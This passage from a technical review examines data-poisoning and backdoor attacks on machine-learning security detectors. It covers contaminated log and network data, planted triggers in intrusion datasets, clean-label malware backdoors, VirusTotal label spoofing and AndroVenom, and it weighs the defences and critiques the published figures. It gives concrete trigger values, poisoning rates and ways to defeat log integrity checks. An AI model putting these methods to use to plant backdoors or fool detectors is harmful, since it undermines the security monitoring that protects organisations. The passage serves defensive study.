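| Clusters | Distance from large groups of similar rows | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a row | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

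Random attack rows did the most damage overall. At the 1% level (roughly 2,800 attack rows among 277,000 normal ones), the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 fell from 0.848 to about 0.335. This kind of detector accepts anything that resembles a few of its training rows, so a small number of attack rows can make a whole attack look normal. Detectors that summarise all the data were more stable.

The test setup may exaggerate how badly the neighbour-based methods fail. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the rows at random, so an added attack row could come from almost the same moment as a test row. An archive containing a different attack from an earlier year would probably do less harm. The setup may also understate the harm, because they set each detector's alarm threshold with clean, correctly labelled data, which an operator with a contaminated archive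 may not have.

PCA did worse on Abilene, where 10% chaff raised its miss rate at least sixfold, because the attacker designed that chaff to tilt PCA's components. Nobody chose these attack rows with PCA in mind, so its result here is weak evidence of safety. The noise test is even weaker evidence, because the noise was random and its typical size was only 15% of each sensor's normal variation, whereas Kravchik's attackers pushed a sensor steadily in one direction.

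### Word counts in text logs

System logs consist mostly of text, and detectors often judge an entry by how unusual its words are. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *NLLog*, built a detector that rewrites each log line as a short sentence stating who did what and how serious it was. A small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The detector averages these over a session, giving more weight to sentences with rare words, and a classifier then labels the session normal or anomalous. The weight of a word is

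log(N / (1 + d))

where N is the number of sentences in the training logs and d is the number that contain the word. In a million sentences, a word that appears in 9 has a weight of about 11.5. If an attacker causes another 9,990 log entries with that word, its weight falls to about 4.6, and a sentence that depends on it counts for much less.

Ndichu and colleagues tested this by contaminating the text from which the detector calculates its word weights. The overall F1 score fell only slightly, from 99.81% to 99.79% on logs from a Hadoop file-storage system and from 97.72% to 97.51% on logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. When they instead used weights frozen from a clean period, the scores returned exactly to their original values.

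Contamination affected some individual sessions more than the averages suggest. In the Hadoop logs, it changed one session's estimated probability of being anomalous by 0.78, which is more than enough to reverse the detector's verdict. This matters because an attacker needs only one session to pass undetected. Ndichu and colleagues do not state how much of the text they contaminated, so the results don't show how much contamination a detector can tolerate. The test also did not include wrong labels, which would affect the classifier directly.

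Padding an attack with harmless log lines was more effective and required no access to training data. When Ndichu and colleagues added 50% more lines to anomalous Hadoop sessions, the detector caught 93.5% of them, down from 100%. Freezing the word weights does not prevent this, because the padding dilutes the session itself. Their threat model assumes that logging is trustworthy, so it excludes attackers who alter entries, forge new kinds of entry or suppress logs. They recommend separate protection against these attackers.

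### Tamper-evident logs

The usual protection against altered entries is a hash chain. The logger stores each entry e with a hash h that also covers the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means the two pieces are joined. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches. If they correct that hash, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder with full control of the log can recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards. They can also delete the newest entries, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, recommends that a second party hold the latest hash and that the verifier know how many entries to expect.

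Accidents can shorten a chain too. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a log of decisions about what AI agents may do. In one test, Shaw crashed a database that confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs, the log lost seven confirmed entries, but every chain still passed verification.

Secret keys can also protect logs from tampering. In the systems that Zhao and colleagues examine, the machine and an outside auditor start with the same secret. The machine uses a key to compute a tag for each entry, then immediately overwrites that key with a new one. An intruder who later takes over the machine finds only the current key and cannot produce valid tags for altered versions of older entries. Some earlier systems stored their tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete recent entries and restore an old tag that matched the remaining ones. Zhao and colleagues'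 own system, Nitro, encrypts the stored tags.

These keys protect only what the machine logged before the intruder gained full control. In some systems, an intruder can also alter an entry during the short delay between the event and its tag. Nitro avoids this by tagging entries immediately inside the operating system's kernel.

Remote write-once storage closes the same gap with hardware. The system sends each entry to a separate device that cannot overwrite it, then waits until the entry is stored. Waiting slows a busy machine, and the operator has to buy the hardware. This approach also shifts trust to whoever runs the storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail, which provides integrity checks for cloud logs, requires customers to trust Amazon.

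None of these methods checks whether an entry is true or whether the event it records was genuine. A tamper-proof log would have preserved the Abilene chaff and the false water levels exactly as it received them.

### Silent sources

A collector can detect suppression only by comparing what it received with what it should have received. To make this possible, each source can number its entries and send a regular signal that it is still running, even when it has nothing to report. The collector can then detect a lost entry from a gap in the numbers and a stopped source from a missing signal. But an intruder who controls the reporting program can keep the signal going and number only the entries they choose to send. A gap is also weak evidence of an attack if the logger often drops entries under load.

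Shaw avoids some of these gaps by withholding each decision until it has saved the log entry. Across 70 test runs with 13 kinds of fault, every decision that reached a client was in the log. If a less strictly controlled agent proceeds without a decision, the client records a gap marker. A similar marker in training data could warn engineers that a quiet period was not necessarily a normal one. But saving the entry first only works when the logger can delay the event it records, and a water sensor, for example, cannot stop the water while it saves a reading.

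### Comparing computers with one another

Comparing reports from many computers may expose an abnormal one. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) follows up the program-launch experiment with tests on tables from 3,149 computers. One defence, which used the median of the reported counts instead of their total, stopped a single attacker from inflating the count for one pair. But suspicious pairs are rare, and at most five honest computers reported each pair tested, so five attackers working together defeated the median for almost every pair, and ten defeated it for all of them.

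A second detector that looked for unusual tables did much better. It measured what share of each computer's launches were suspicious and rejected tables with abnormal shares before they reached the main detector. It caught all 1,000 poisoned tables for every pair in the single-attacker tests. When up to 50 computers shared the work of an attack, it missed at most one of them.

In three months of real use, with no known poisoning, the filter rejected between 20 and 80 of the roughly 40,000 tables that arrived each day. The researchers examined 20 computers that it had repeatedly flagged. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, and several others were installing or running unusual but harmless software. Two were undergoing authorised test attacks, so excluding their data from training was correct. Patel counts most of the remaining rejections as false positives. Excluding the same servers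 every day could also leave the main detector with a poor model of normal server behaviour.

Comparing sources fails if the attacker controls enough of them, or if every computer accurately records the same staged event. It also helps less when there are few independent sources. Kravchik and colleagues note that a plant's backup sensors protect against faults but often share a location and supplier with the main sensors, so an attacker who can reach one set can probably reach the other.

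### A frozen clean baseline

The detector that screened those tables had trained on seven days of data, and its operators left it unchanged for three months while the main detector retrained daily. Gradual poisoning of the main detector therefore could not change the criteria for screening new data. Frozen word weights protect NLLog in the same way. An operator could also keep an old version of any detector and investigate when its results start to differ from the retrained version's.

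If the baseline period already contained poisoned data, freezing the baseline preserves it. Slow changes that stay within the baseline's limits also go undetected. Normal activity can also change so much that the baseline stops being useful. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two datasets recorded at different times on one industrial testbed, in which drift made a detector trained on the older data useless. The operator then needs a new baseline, but must first find out whether new equipment or an attacker changed the readings.

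## Hidden triggers in shared intrusion and malware datasets

The detectors on Abilene and in the water plant were trained on unlabelled records of their own surroundings, but many others are trained on labelled tables that someone else compiled and published. Whoever compiles such a table can pair any values with any label, which is enough to plant a backdoor in a detector trained on it.

A network intrusion dataset usually has one row per flow. Here a flow is a single connection between two computers, not all the traffic between two sites as it was on Abilene. The last row of the table below is poisoned.

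| Flow | Packets | Duration (s) | Total gap between replies (s) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 48 | 6.2 | 5.9 | benign |
| Software update | 900 | 21.0 | 20.8 | benign |
| Password guessing | 61 | 1.4 | 1.2 | malicious |
| Password guessing | 62 | 1.4 | 1.3 | malicious |
| Password guessing, altered | 62 | 1.4 | 77.7 | benign |

The attacker copied a password-guessing flow, changed its reply gap to 77.7 seconds and changed its label to "benign". Everything else in the row looks malicious, so a model can fit the label only by using the gap. A decision tree could add a branch that classifies any flow with a gap near 77.7 seconds as benign. Hardly any ordinary flow reaches that branch, so accuracy on test data barely changes. The attacker can then evade detection by giving malicious flows the same gap.

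The attacker could also put the 77.7 into web-browsing rows and leave their labels unchanged. This clean-label version is harder because the model already classifies web browsing correctly and gains little from learning the extra rule.

### A few hundred poisoned flows

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) measured how little poisoned data such a backdoor needs. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of staged attacks on an imitation company. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018* page, 50 machines attacked the company, which had 420 computers and 30 servers, and the program CICFlowMeter reduced the captured traffic to 80 features per flow.

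Spelter and colleagues' detector is a neural network that classifies flows as benign or as a type of attack. Its five hidden layers shrink from 512 neurons to 32. The researchers trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They focused on the four most common kinds of attack: botnet traffic, brute-force password guessing, denial-of-service floods, and floods from many machines at once. They then altered one feature in 0.0005% to 1% of the training data and measured how often attacks with the trigger passed as benign.

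The paper does not state the size of its training set, but other sources make it possible to convert the percentages roughly into records. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2* lists 18,893,708 flows in a version made from the same captured traffic. An 80% share is about 15.1 million flows, and 0.001% of that is about 150. The table uses this estimate and shows the results for brute-force traffic.

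| Poisoned share of training data | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of flows | 150 | 300 | 760 | 1,500 |
| Attack success rate | 28% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The count depends on how the software divides traffic into flows. York University's *Large-Scale Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CSE-CIC-IDS2018)* has 46 million records, which would raise 150 to about 370. One person could type either number of records by hand.

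Spelter and colleagues present a poisoning rate of 0.001% as enough for a highly effective backdoor. That holds for their best features, averaged over the four kinds of attack, but on brute-force traffic the trigger failed more than half the time at that rate. They also do not say whether they relabelled attack flows or altered benign ones. A dishonest publisher could do either, but someone who can only contribute traffic could not change the labels.

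### Timing and packet rates

Features that measure time made the best triggers. The total time between replies, the total time between the sender's packets and the longest gap in the flow all gave the attack close to 100% success at very low poisoning rates. Features that count packets per second needed much more poisoned data.

Spelter and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from how developers rescale data before training. CICFlowMeter cuts off a flow after 120 seconds, so durations and gaps are limited. Packet rates have no comparable limit, since two packets one microsecond apart count as two million packets per second. After rescaling, a few enormous rates would make 5 and 500 packets per second almost identical, so a trigger value in that range would hardly change the network's input.

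Packet rates seem to be weak triggers only when the attacker uses one of them alone. When Spelter and colleagues altered both the sender's packet rate and the rate for the whole flow, the attack's success rate approached 100% even at the lowest poisoning levels. Altering a pair of timing features succeeded 80% of the time on brute-force traffic at a poisoning level of 0.002%, and accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

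All of these experiments changed numbers in a table, but real traffic can produce only some combinations of those numbers. The altered row in the first example is impossible, because the gaps between replies cannot add up to 77.7 seconds in a flow that lasted 1.4 seconds. A developer could find such rows by checking whether the columns agree. The attacker also has to reproduce the trigger in a live attack, where longer gaps would also change the duration, the average gap and the packet rates. A sender can pause between its own packets, but the gaps between replies depend partly on the server. Spelter and colleagues did not test the backdoor on live traffic, so their success rates probably overstate how well a real attack would work.

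### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted copy

Spelter and colleagues' proposed defence first searches the finished model for triggers. It takes a sample of attack flows and changes one feature at a time in three ways: adding the same amount to every flow, replacing the value with a fixed number, and drawing values from real benign flows. For each feature, it looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model classify at least a set share of the attacks, such as 80%, as benign.

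A small δ suggests poisoning but doesn't prove it, because clean models also react strongly to some features. In one test, Spelter and colleagues poisoned the packet rate of the replies, but the raw search ranked that feature only 21st, with a δ of 4.0 on the rescaled data. The top-ranked feature, the variation in the gaps between the sender's packets, had not been poisoned, yet changing it by 0.48 made the model label 80% of the attacks benign.

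The dataset itself makes such reactions more likely. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers that each used a single feature. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a classifier using the initial window size, a setting for how much data a computer will accept at once, identified floods from a tool called Hulk almost perfectly. On the same institute's 2017 dataset, a classifier using that feature identified no Hulk flows. The link between window size and Hulk is an accident of how the institute staged the attacks, and a model could easily learn it without any poisoning.

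Spelter and colleagues therefore run the same search on a second model and look for differences. They make this model by knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The second network has the same design as the original but learns only from a small set of data the developer trusts. If none of that data contains the trigger, the copy should share the original's ordinary sensitivities but not its backdoor.

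For each feature, let a be the difference between the two models' δ values, and b the difference between their highest attack success rates. Both are divided by the largest such difference for any feature, so they run from 0 to 1. The feature's score is

(a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3

When flow duration was the poisoned feature, it had the largest difference in δ, so its a was 1. Its b was 0.88, so it scored 1.07, and the runner-up scored 0.67. The poisoned packet rate that had ranked 21st rose to first with a score of 0.99.

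The method was less precise when the poisoned feature was the total gap between replies. That feature scored 0.89, while the unaltered packet rate of the replies scored 0.91. These scores, from Spelter and colleagues' own table, contradict their claim that the poisoned feature consistently scores well above the others. A defender who started with the packet rate would still have been close to the poisoned feature, since both describe the timing of replies.

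A more serious problem is that the scores are relative, so the feature with the largest difference always scores at least 0.67, even if the model is clean. Spelter and colleagues report no scores for an unpoisoned model, so their results show that the method can help locate a trigger, but not that it can determine whether one exists.

The trusted data is also hard to get when the whole table comes from one publisher. A developer could record and label some traffic on their own network, but a model trained on that traffic might differ from the suspect model only because the networks differ.

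Once the search has identified a feature, the developer can delete or correct the training rows that contain the suspicious value and retrain the model. Spelter and colleagues describe this option but give no results for it. They tested neuron pruning, which does not require the original training data. The developer compares how each neuron responds with and without the trigger, then switches off the neurons with the largest differences until the trigger mostly stops working. A short round of training on new, clean data repairs the damage that pruning does to ordinary performance.

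Pruning reduced the trigger's success rate on brute-force traffic to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning levels tested. At the other level, 0.005%, the trigger still worked in 26% of cases, and the cause is unknown. This was the lowest level at which the trigger had worked every time before pruning.

### Harmless programs in malware feeds

Threat-intelligence platforms often supply training files for malware detectors, which makes them an obvious target for clean-label poisoning. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) shows how to plant a backdoor through them. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain the trigger, and the platform's antivirus products correctly label them benign. Later, the attacker puts the same trigger into malware so that a detector trained on those files will classify it as benign.

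The main tests used EMBER, a collection of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training examples and 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues chose the trigger using SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushes a prediction towards "malicious" or "benign". Their strongest attack picks features with a large overall influence, then gives them values that push only weakly in either direction, so little evidence counteracts the poisoned files.

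A detector built from decision trees missed more than 97% of the malware carrying an eight-feature trigger when 6,000 poisoned files made up 1% of its training set. It still missed more than half when poisoned files made up 0.25%. Its false positive rate changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Those figures are for an attacker who can set any feature, but changing a real program without breaking it is harder. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could adjust 17 of the features in arbitrary Windows programs. When the attacker could change only these, the best attack's success rate at 1% poisoning fell to 44%, and regaining the earlier rate took about 2% poisoning. In a test on 200 programs, every harmless one that the tool managed to alter kept its benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked. An attacker with only a substitute model and a fifth of the training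 data succeeded about 11% of the time at 1% poisoning and 40% at 4%.

Severi and colleagues also designed a blended trigger, made from values that already occur together in harmless programs. It succeeded only 17% of the time under the same restrictions, but it was much harder to find. The table shows what each of three defences removed from the decision-tree detector's training data when it contained 6,000 poisoned files.

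| Defence | Strongest trigger: poisoned files removed | Clean benign files removed | Blended trigger: poisoned files removed | Clean benign files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which looks for tight groups | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures, which look for extremes along the main direction of variation | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest, which looks for files that are easy to separate | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

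The isolation forest removed every file with the strongest trigger and restored detection to 99%, but only because the researchers limited it to the 32 most important features. That limit assumes the defender knows the attacker will target those features. When the forest used all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. Against the blended trigger, it removed 44 clean files for every poisoned one.

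*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) makes the blended trigger's low success rate look less reassuring. Utomo and colleagues planted a trigger of this type in benign programs that resemble malware, where a model is least certain and the extra rule improves its predictions most. At 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on EMBER's 2018 data, and the isolation forest removed none of the poison. On data from 2024, the attack succeeded 72% of the time, and the forest removed 3% of the poison. But Utomo and colleagues changed only the numbers in the table, not the programs themselves, so they did not have to keep any program working.

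### Accidental errors in the same kind of data

Anyone checking a public intrusion dataset for tampering will first find many accidental errors. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the captured packets behind CIC-IDS2017, the predecessor of the 2018 dataset, and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of its flows.

Most of the changes came from an error in how CICFlowMeter detected the end of a connection. Each side sends a closing signal when it has finished, but the tool ended the flow at the first signal. The last few packets then became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset, and a classifier could learn to recognise them instead of the attacks.

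The labels were also flawed because the institute labelled every flow between an attacker's machine and a victim's during a certain period as an attack, whatever the flow contained. Many of these connections had failed or carried no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues moved them to a new category, "attempted", which reduced the web password-guessing class from 1,365 flows to 151 and the botnet class from 2,208 to 738.

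The drops in all the attack classes add up to about 9,100 flows, or 0.4% of the repaired dataset. (The total in Engelen and colleagues' published table, 447,362, is actually the number of benign flows that disappeared in the earlier repair.) Some errors had the opposite effect. The tool occasionally swapped a flow's source and destination, which could cause an attack to be labelled benign.

Overall accuracy revealed none of this. A classifier scored 99% on both the original and the corrected data, even though it found only 45% of the botnet flows in the original and 99% after the correction.

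CIC-IDS2017 needed a second correction to fix mislabelled port scans that the first had overlooked, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, which presents that second correction, warns that practitioners often treat labels as the truth and rarely verify them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (late 2026) still describes having to remove duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release.

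The 2018 dataset has similar faults. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in how the institute ran the attacks, calculated the features and assigned the labels. According to Flood and colleagues, whole stages of the infiltration attack are labelled benign. The password-guessing attack on the file-transfer service FTP targeted a closed port, and *NetSentry* (2022) notes that the attack's traffic consists only of connection requests and resets.

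Flood and colleagues estimated how much of the data was mislabelled by comparing each flow with its four nearest neighbours. For 65% of infiltration flows and 56% of flows from a slow web attack, most of the neighbours had a different label. Many of the slow web attack flows resemble the failed FTP attack. For most of the large flood attacks, the figure was zero. This measure is rough because a correctly labelled flow can also resemble a different class.

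These faults affect how far the results of Spelter and colleagues generalise, since they cite the original release of the dataset. Their clean model often confused denial-of-service floods with brute-force attacks, possibly because of the failed attacks. Flood and colleagues also found that the flows within each brute-force class are mostly near-copies, so a trigger that works on one will probably work on nearly all. This might explain why the success rate jumped from 28% to 100% between 150 and 760 poisoned flows. More varied attacks might require more poisoned flows.

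### Could deliberate errors hide among them?

Poisoned flows could easily be few enough to hide among labelling errors. Engelen and colleagues relabelled 0.4% of flows, which is 400 times the 0.001% that Spelter and colleagues tested. Few users would look for them. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 research papers that relied on such datasets and found evidence in only a few that the researchers had examined the captured packets.

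The pattern of errors in a dataset is better evidence of poisoning than the number of errors. A faulty labelling rule affects every flow that meets some condition, such as running at a certain time or reaching a closed port. A planted trigger ties one unusual value to one label, and no mistake in the recording process explains the link. Comparing a flow's label with those of its neighbours might expose an attack flow relabelled as benign, because the flows around it would still be labelled malicious. But that check would also flag thousands of accidental errors, and it would miss a clean-label trigger, because the flow carrying it has the same correct label as its neighbours.

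Rebuilding the table from the captured packets is a better defence. If someone has changed a gap to 77.7 seconds in the table but not in the capture, the recalculated value will be correct. This would remove the poison, though the developer might never notice it among the fifth of the rows that would change anyway. Liu and colleagues published their labelling code so that others can repeat the process.

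This depends on the captures being genuine. The instructions for that code, *CNS2022 Code* (2022), tell users to delete one capture file from the 2018 dataset because it contains the previous day's traffic. The file's name ends in "Copy", so it was presumably included by mistake, but a file added by an attacker would also yield extra flows. If an attacker sent trigger traffic while the institute was recording, there would be no erroneous file to delete.

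An attacker could also publish a poisoned dataset as a correction to an existing one. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists improved versions of both datasets and a separate rebuild of the 2017 one, and York University has since released another version of the 2018 data with new features and labels. Users expect a corrected dataset to differ from the original in many rows, so the poisoned changes would not arouse suspicion. Users can check a corrected dataset only if its publisher also supplies the code that turns the original captures into the new table.

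## False malware labels obtained through VirusTotal

The institute that made the 2017 and 2018 intrusion datasets staged the attacks itself, so it knew which machines were attacking. Nobody knows in the same way whether a program found on the internet is malicious. A company can label its own alerts using analysts' verdicts, but analysts have not examined most of the programs in a large malware collection, so developers often take the labels from antivirus products. In label spoofing, an attacker makes those products misjudge a file, which sets the file's label without requiring access to the dataset.

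### From dozens of verdicts to one label

VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, scans any uploaded file with about 70 antivirus engines, the parts of antivirus products that inspect files. It stores the file and each engine's verdict, and shares both with security companies. An engine that flags a file usually also names a malware family, a group of programs that share code.

Each file in a training table needs one label, so the developer chooses how many VirusTotal engines must flag a file before it is labelled malicious. With a threshold of four, a file flagged by three engines is labelled benign. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *Maat* (2020) cites earlier studies that required one, three or four engines, or half of them. On a set of Android apps that researchers had labelled by hand, thresholds of three and four engines gave more accurate labels than thresholds of one engine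 or half the engines. *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and noted that its engines often disagree.

The label can also change while the file stays the same. VirusTotal regularly adds and removes engines, and according to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), this mostly affects the labels of recent malware. VirusTotal doesn't rescan old files unless a user asks, so a label partly depends on when the file was last scanned.

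Developers treat the vote as correct mainly because they have too many files to check by hand. Agreement among engines also looks like strong evidence. If each of 62 engines wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of five or more flagging a given harmless file would be about 1 in 2,500.

VirusTotal's original operator, Hispasec, never endorsed the service for validating samples, according to the post *Cascading false positives*. An analyst from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab and one from its competitor ESET wrote the post together for Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist.

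### Votes that copy one another

The 1-in-2,500 figure is correct only if antivirus engines make mistakes independently, and they don't. AV-Comparatives (2025), a testing laboratory, notes that one vendor may license its detection engine to another. A mistake in that engine can then count as two votes.

Vendors have also copied each other's verdicts. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it falsely, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it. In 2010, Kaspersky Lab repeated the experiment with 20 clean files and added false detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten files.

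Kaspersky Lab's analyst conceded that some of these detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules that flag anything resembling malware. Comparison with the ten files that had no planted detection could have shown how many, but the post gives no result for those files. Dr.Web, a competitor, ran a similar test without planting a detection. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told Krebs on Security (2015) that seven antivirus products flagged Dr.Web's slightly modified clean files at first, and that half of all the products did a week later.

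Copying on this scale would make a threshold of four or five engines nearly useless, because enough vendors could repeat one company's mistake to meet it. But these experiments are old, and by 2015 security executives were telling Reuters that vendors had become less willing to accept competitors' verdicts, so it is unclear how much copying remains.

### Ransomware that did not run

Researchers at the security company McAfee once noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they found that someone had submitted many samples of the family to VirusTotal within a short time.

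The samples contained equivalent text strings, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. They also had the same compile time, the moment when source code is turned into a runnable file. Independently built programs would hardly ever share it. The researchers concluded that someone had produced the samples from one original file, using a tool that rewrites a program's instructions. Some of the copies could no longer run after the rewriting, but they still received the family's label.

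Another account of the case, *added VirusTotal case-study*, adds that most of the copies could not run and lists the poisoning of the dataset used to train machine-learning models as the outcome. Neither account measures any change in a trained model or identifies who uploaded the files. The uploader might have wanted to poison detectors, or might only have been testing which changes antivirus products would miss.

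It is also debatable whether the labels were wrong. A broken copy of ransomware harms nobody, so it is benign if judged by its behaviour. But most of its code comes from real ransomware, so a detector that learns from code might still learn something useful from it. Hundreds of near-copies are more likely to do damage by giving one family too much weight in training. A developer could limit that by keeping only one file from each group with the same strings and compile time.

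### Doctored files and the Kaspersky allegations

In 2012 and 2013, somebody caused false alarms about software that people actually used. Eugene Kaspersky, who runs Kaspersky Lab, gives the fullest account of the method in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015). He writes that the company repeatedly received slightly modified copies of legitimate programs through VirusTotal and similar channels. Someone had added malicious code to them, possibly where automated systems would look for it. The company's systems classified the copies as malicious and stored them in its malware database.

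A few dozen doctored files caused false detections later, when the makers of the real programs released updates. Kaspersky Lab's systems compared the new versions with the database, found close matches and flagged them. In November 2012, its products wrongly flagged files from the game platform Steam, the messaging program QQ and the Russian company Mail.ru.

Other antivirus makers had similar trouble. In March 2013, many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, took about six hours to trace the problem to a doctored copy of a legitimate file, and his team eventually found thousands more. AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. Its former technology chief said they stopped after the company set up filters and improved its engine.

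In August 2015, Reuters reported an allegation that Kaspersky Lab had carried out such attacks itself (iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals: Ex-employees*). Two anonymous former employees said the company had tried for more than ten years to make competitors flag harmless files as malware, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he believed were copying his software.

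Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied running a secret campaign against competitors and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged the 2010 experiment, which it had publicised at the time, and said the files it used could not have caused false alarms about real software. Eugene Kaspersky also denied the allegations and pointed out that his company had been a victim in 2012.

Reuters then published excerpts from emails that it said Eugene Kaspersky had written in 2009. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, the writer of one email wanted to hit AVG with false detections, and another email described earlier use of the tactic against a competitor in China. The emails do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG. Kaspersky Lab said they might not be genuine and had come from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

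Several companies separately described receiving doctored files, so the files almost certainly existed, but nobody has established who made them. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit. Antivirus vendors discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, where one theory was that an unnamed vendor was responsible and another was that malware authors were behind them, studying how to avoid detection. The total damage is also unknown, because antivirus products raise false alarms for many other reasons. These accounts concern the vendors' own databases and detection systems, and don't show that the false verdicts reached an outside developer's training data.

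### A recognised file inside a harmless app

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026, studies that last step for Android apps. Lan and colleagues say they are the first, to their knowledge, to identify and analyse attacks that make antivirus software flag legitimate files. But the doctored files of 2012 and 2013 worked in much the same way, so the newer part of their work is the study of what happens when a detector trains on the false labels.

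The AndroVenom method relies on a mismatch between what antivirus engines inspect and what the detector's training data contains. An Android app is an archive containing program code, a list of permissions, and supporting files such as images and screen layouts. The attacker adds a tiny file that many engines already recognise as malware. The app still works normally and does nothing harmful. The engines correctly flag the added file, but the detector's developer then labels the whole app as malware.

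The software that turns apps into training features ignores the folder that holds the added file. In the training table, the altered app has the same features as the harmless original but is labeled "malicious". The attacker has in effect flipped a label without having access to it. In clean-label malware poisoning, by contrast, antivirus products label the attacker's harmless files correctly.

Lan and colleagues chose ten malicious files, each under 5 kilobytes and of a type found in at least 85% of ordinary apps. They added one file to each of thousands of benign apps and uploaded a random 160 of the modified apps to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. (The paper's introduction gives an average of 20, which its own measurements do not support.) The family label always matched the added file, so an attacker can also choose the family.

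Adding a file means unpacking and rebuilding the app, which might itself look suspicious. As a control, the researchers rebuilt 20,284 benign apps without adding anything and submitted them, and no engine flagged any of them.

Thirteen detections exceed a threshold of one, three or four engines but fall far short of 31, which is half of 62. A developer who required half the engines to agree would probably have labelled the altered apps benign. However, that rule was less accurate than a threshold of three or four on the hand-labelled apps in *Maat*.

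The researchers also tested antivirus apps on simulated phones without internet access. Nine of the 14 products worked offline, and each of the 19,067 altered apps that could be installed was flagged by at least one of them. The paper gives the average detection rate as 2%, but a single detection among nine products is already 11%. The figure may instead mean an average of two products, which would be too few to meet a threshold of three.

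### Training on false labels

Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack, because uploading thousands of falsely labelled apps would have polluted data that other people use. Their dataset contained about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, and they used 80% of it for training. In the general version of the attack, they changed the labels of randomly chosen benign apps to "malicious".

The researchers tested three ways of describing an app. Drebin lists the permissions, system functions and network addresses the app uses. MaMaDroid records how likely one kind of function call is to follow another, and MalScan measures how central each function is in a map of the calls between functions. For Drebin, the researchers trained three models: a linear model, which adds up one weight per feature; a neural network; and boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each corrects the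 errors of the earlier ones. For MaMaDroid and MalScan, they trained a random forest each, which combines many separate decision trees.

The table shows the percentage of malware that each detector caught with its alarm threshold set to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% or 0.1%. False labels raise the scores of some harmless apps, so keeping the same FPR requires a higher threshold, which lets more malware through.

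| Detector | 1% FPR: clean data | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 0.1% FPR: clean data | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 92.4 | 91.4 | 74.6 | 60.1 | 56.9 | 39.7 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 96.5 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3 | 88.3 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 43.3 | 6.2 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 56.4 | 50.1 |
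| MalScan, random forest | 88.4 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 67.8 | 66.0 | 62.8 |

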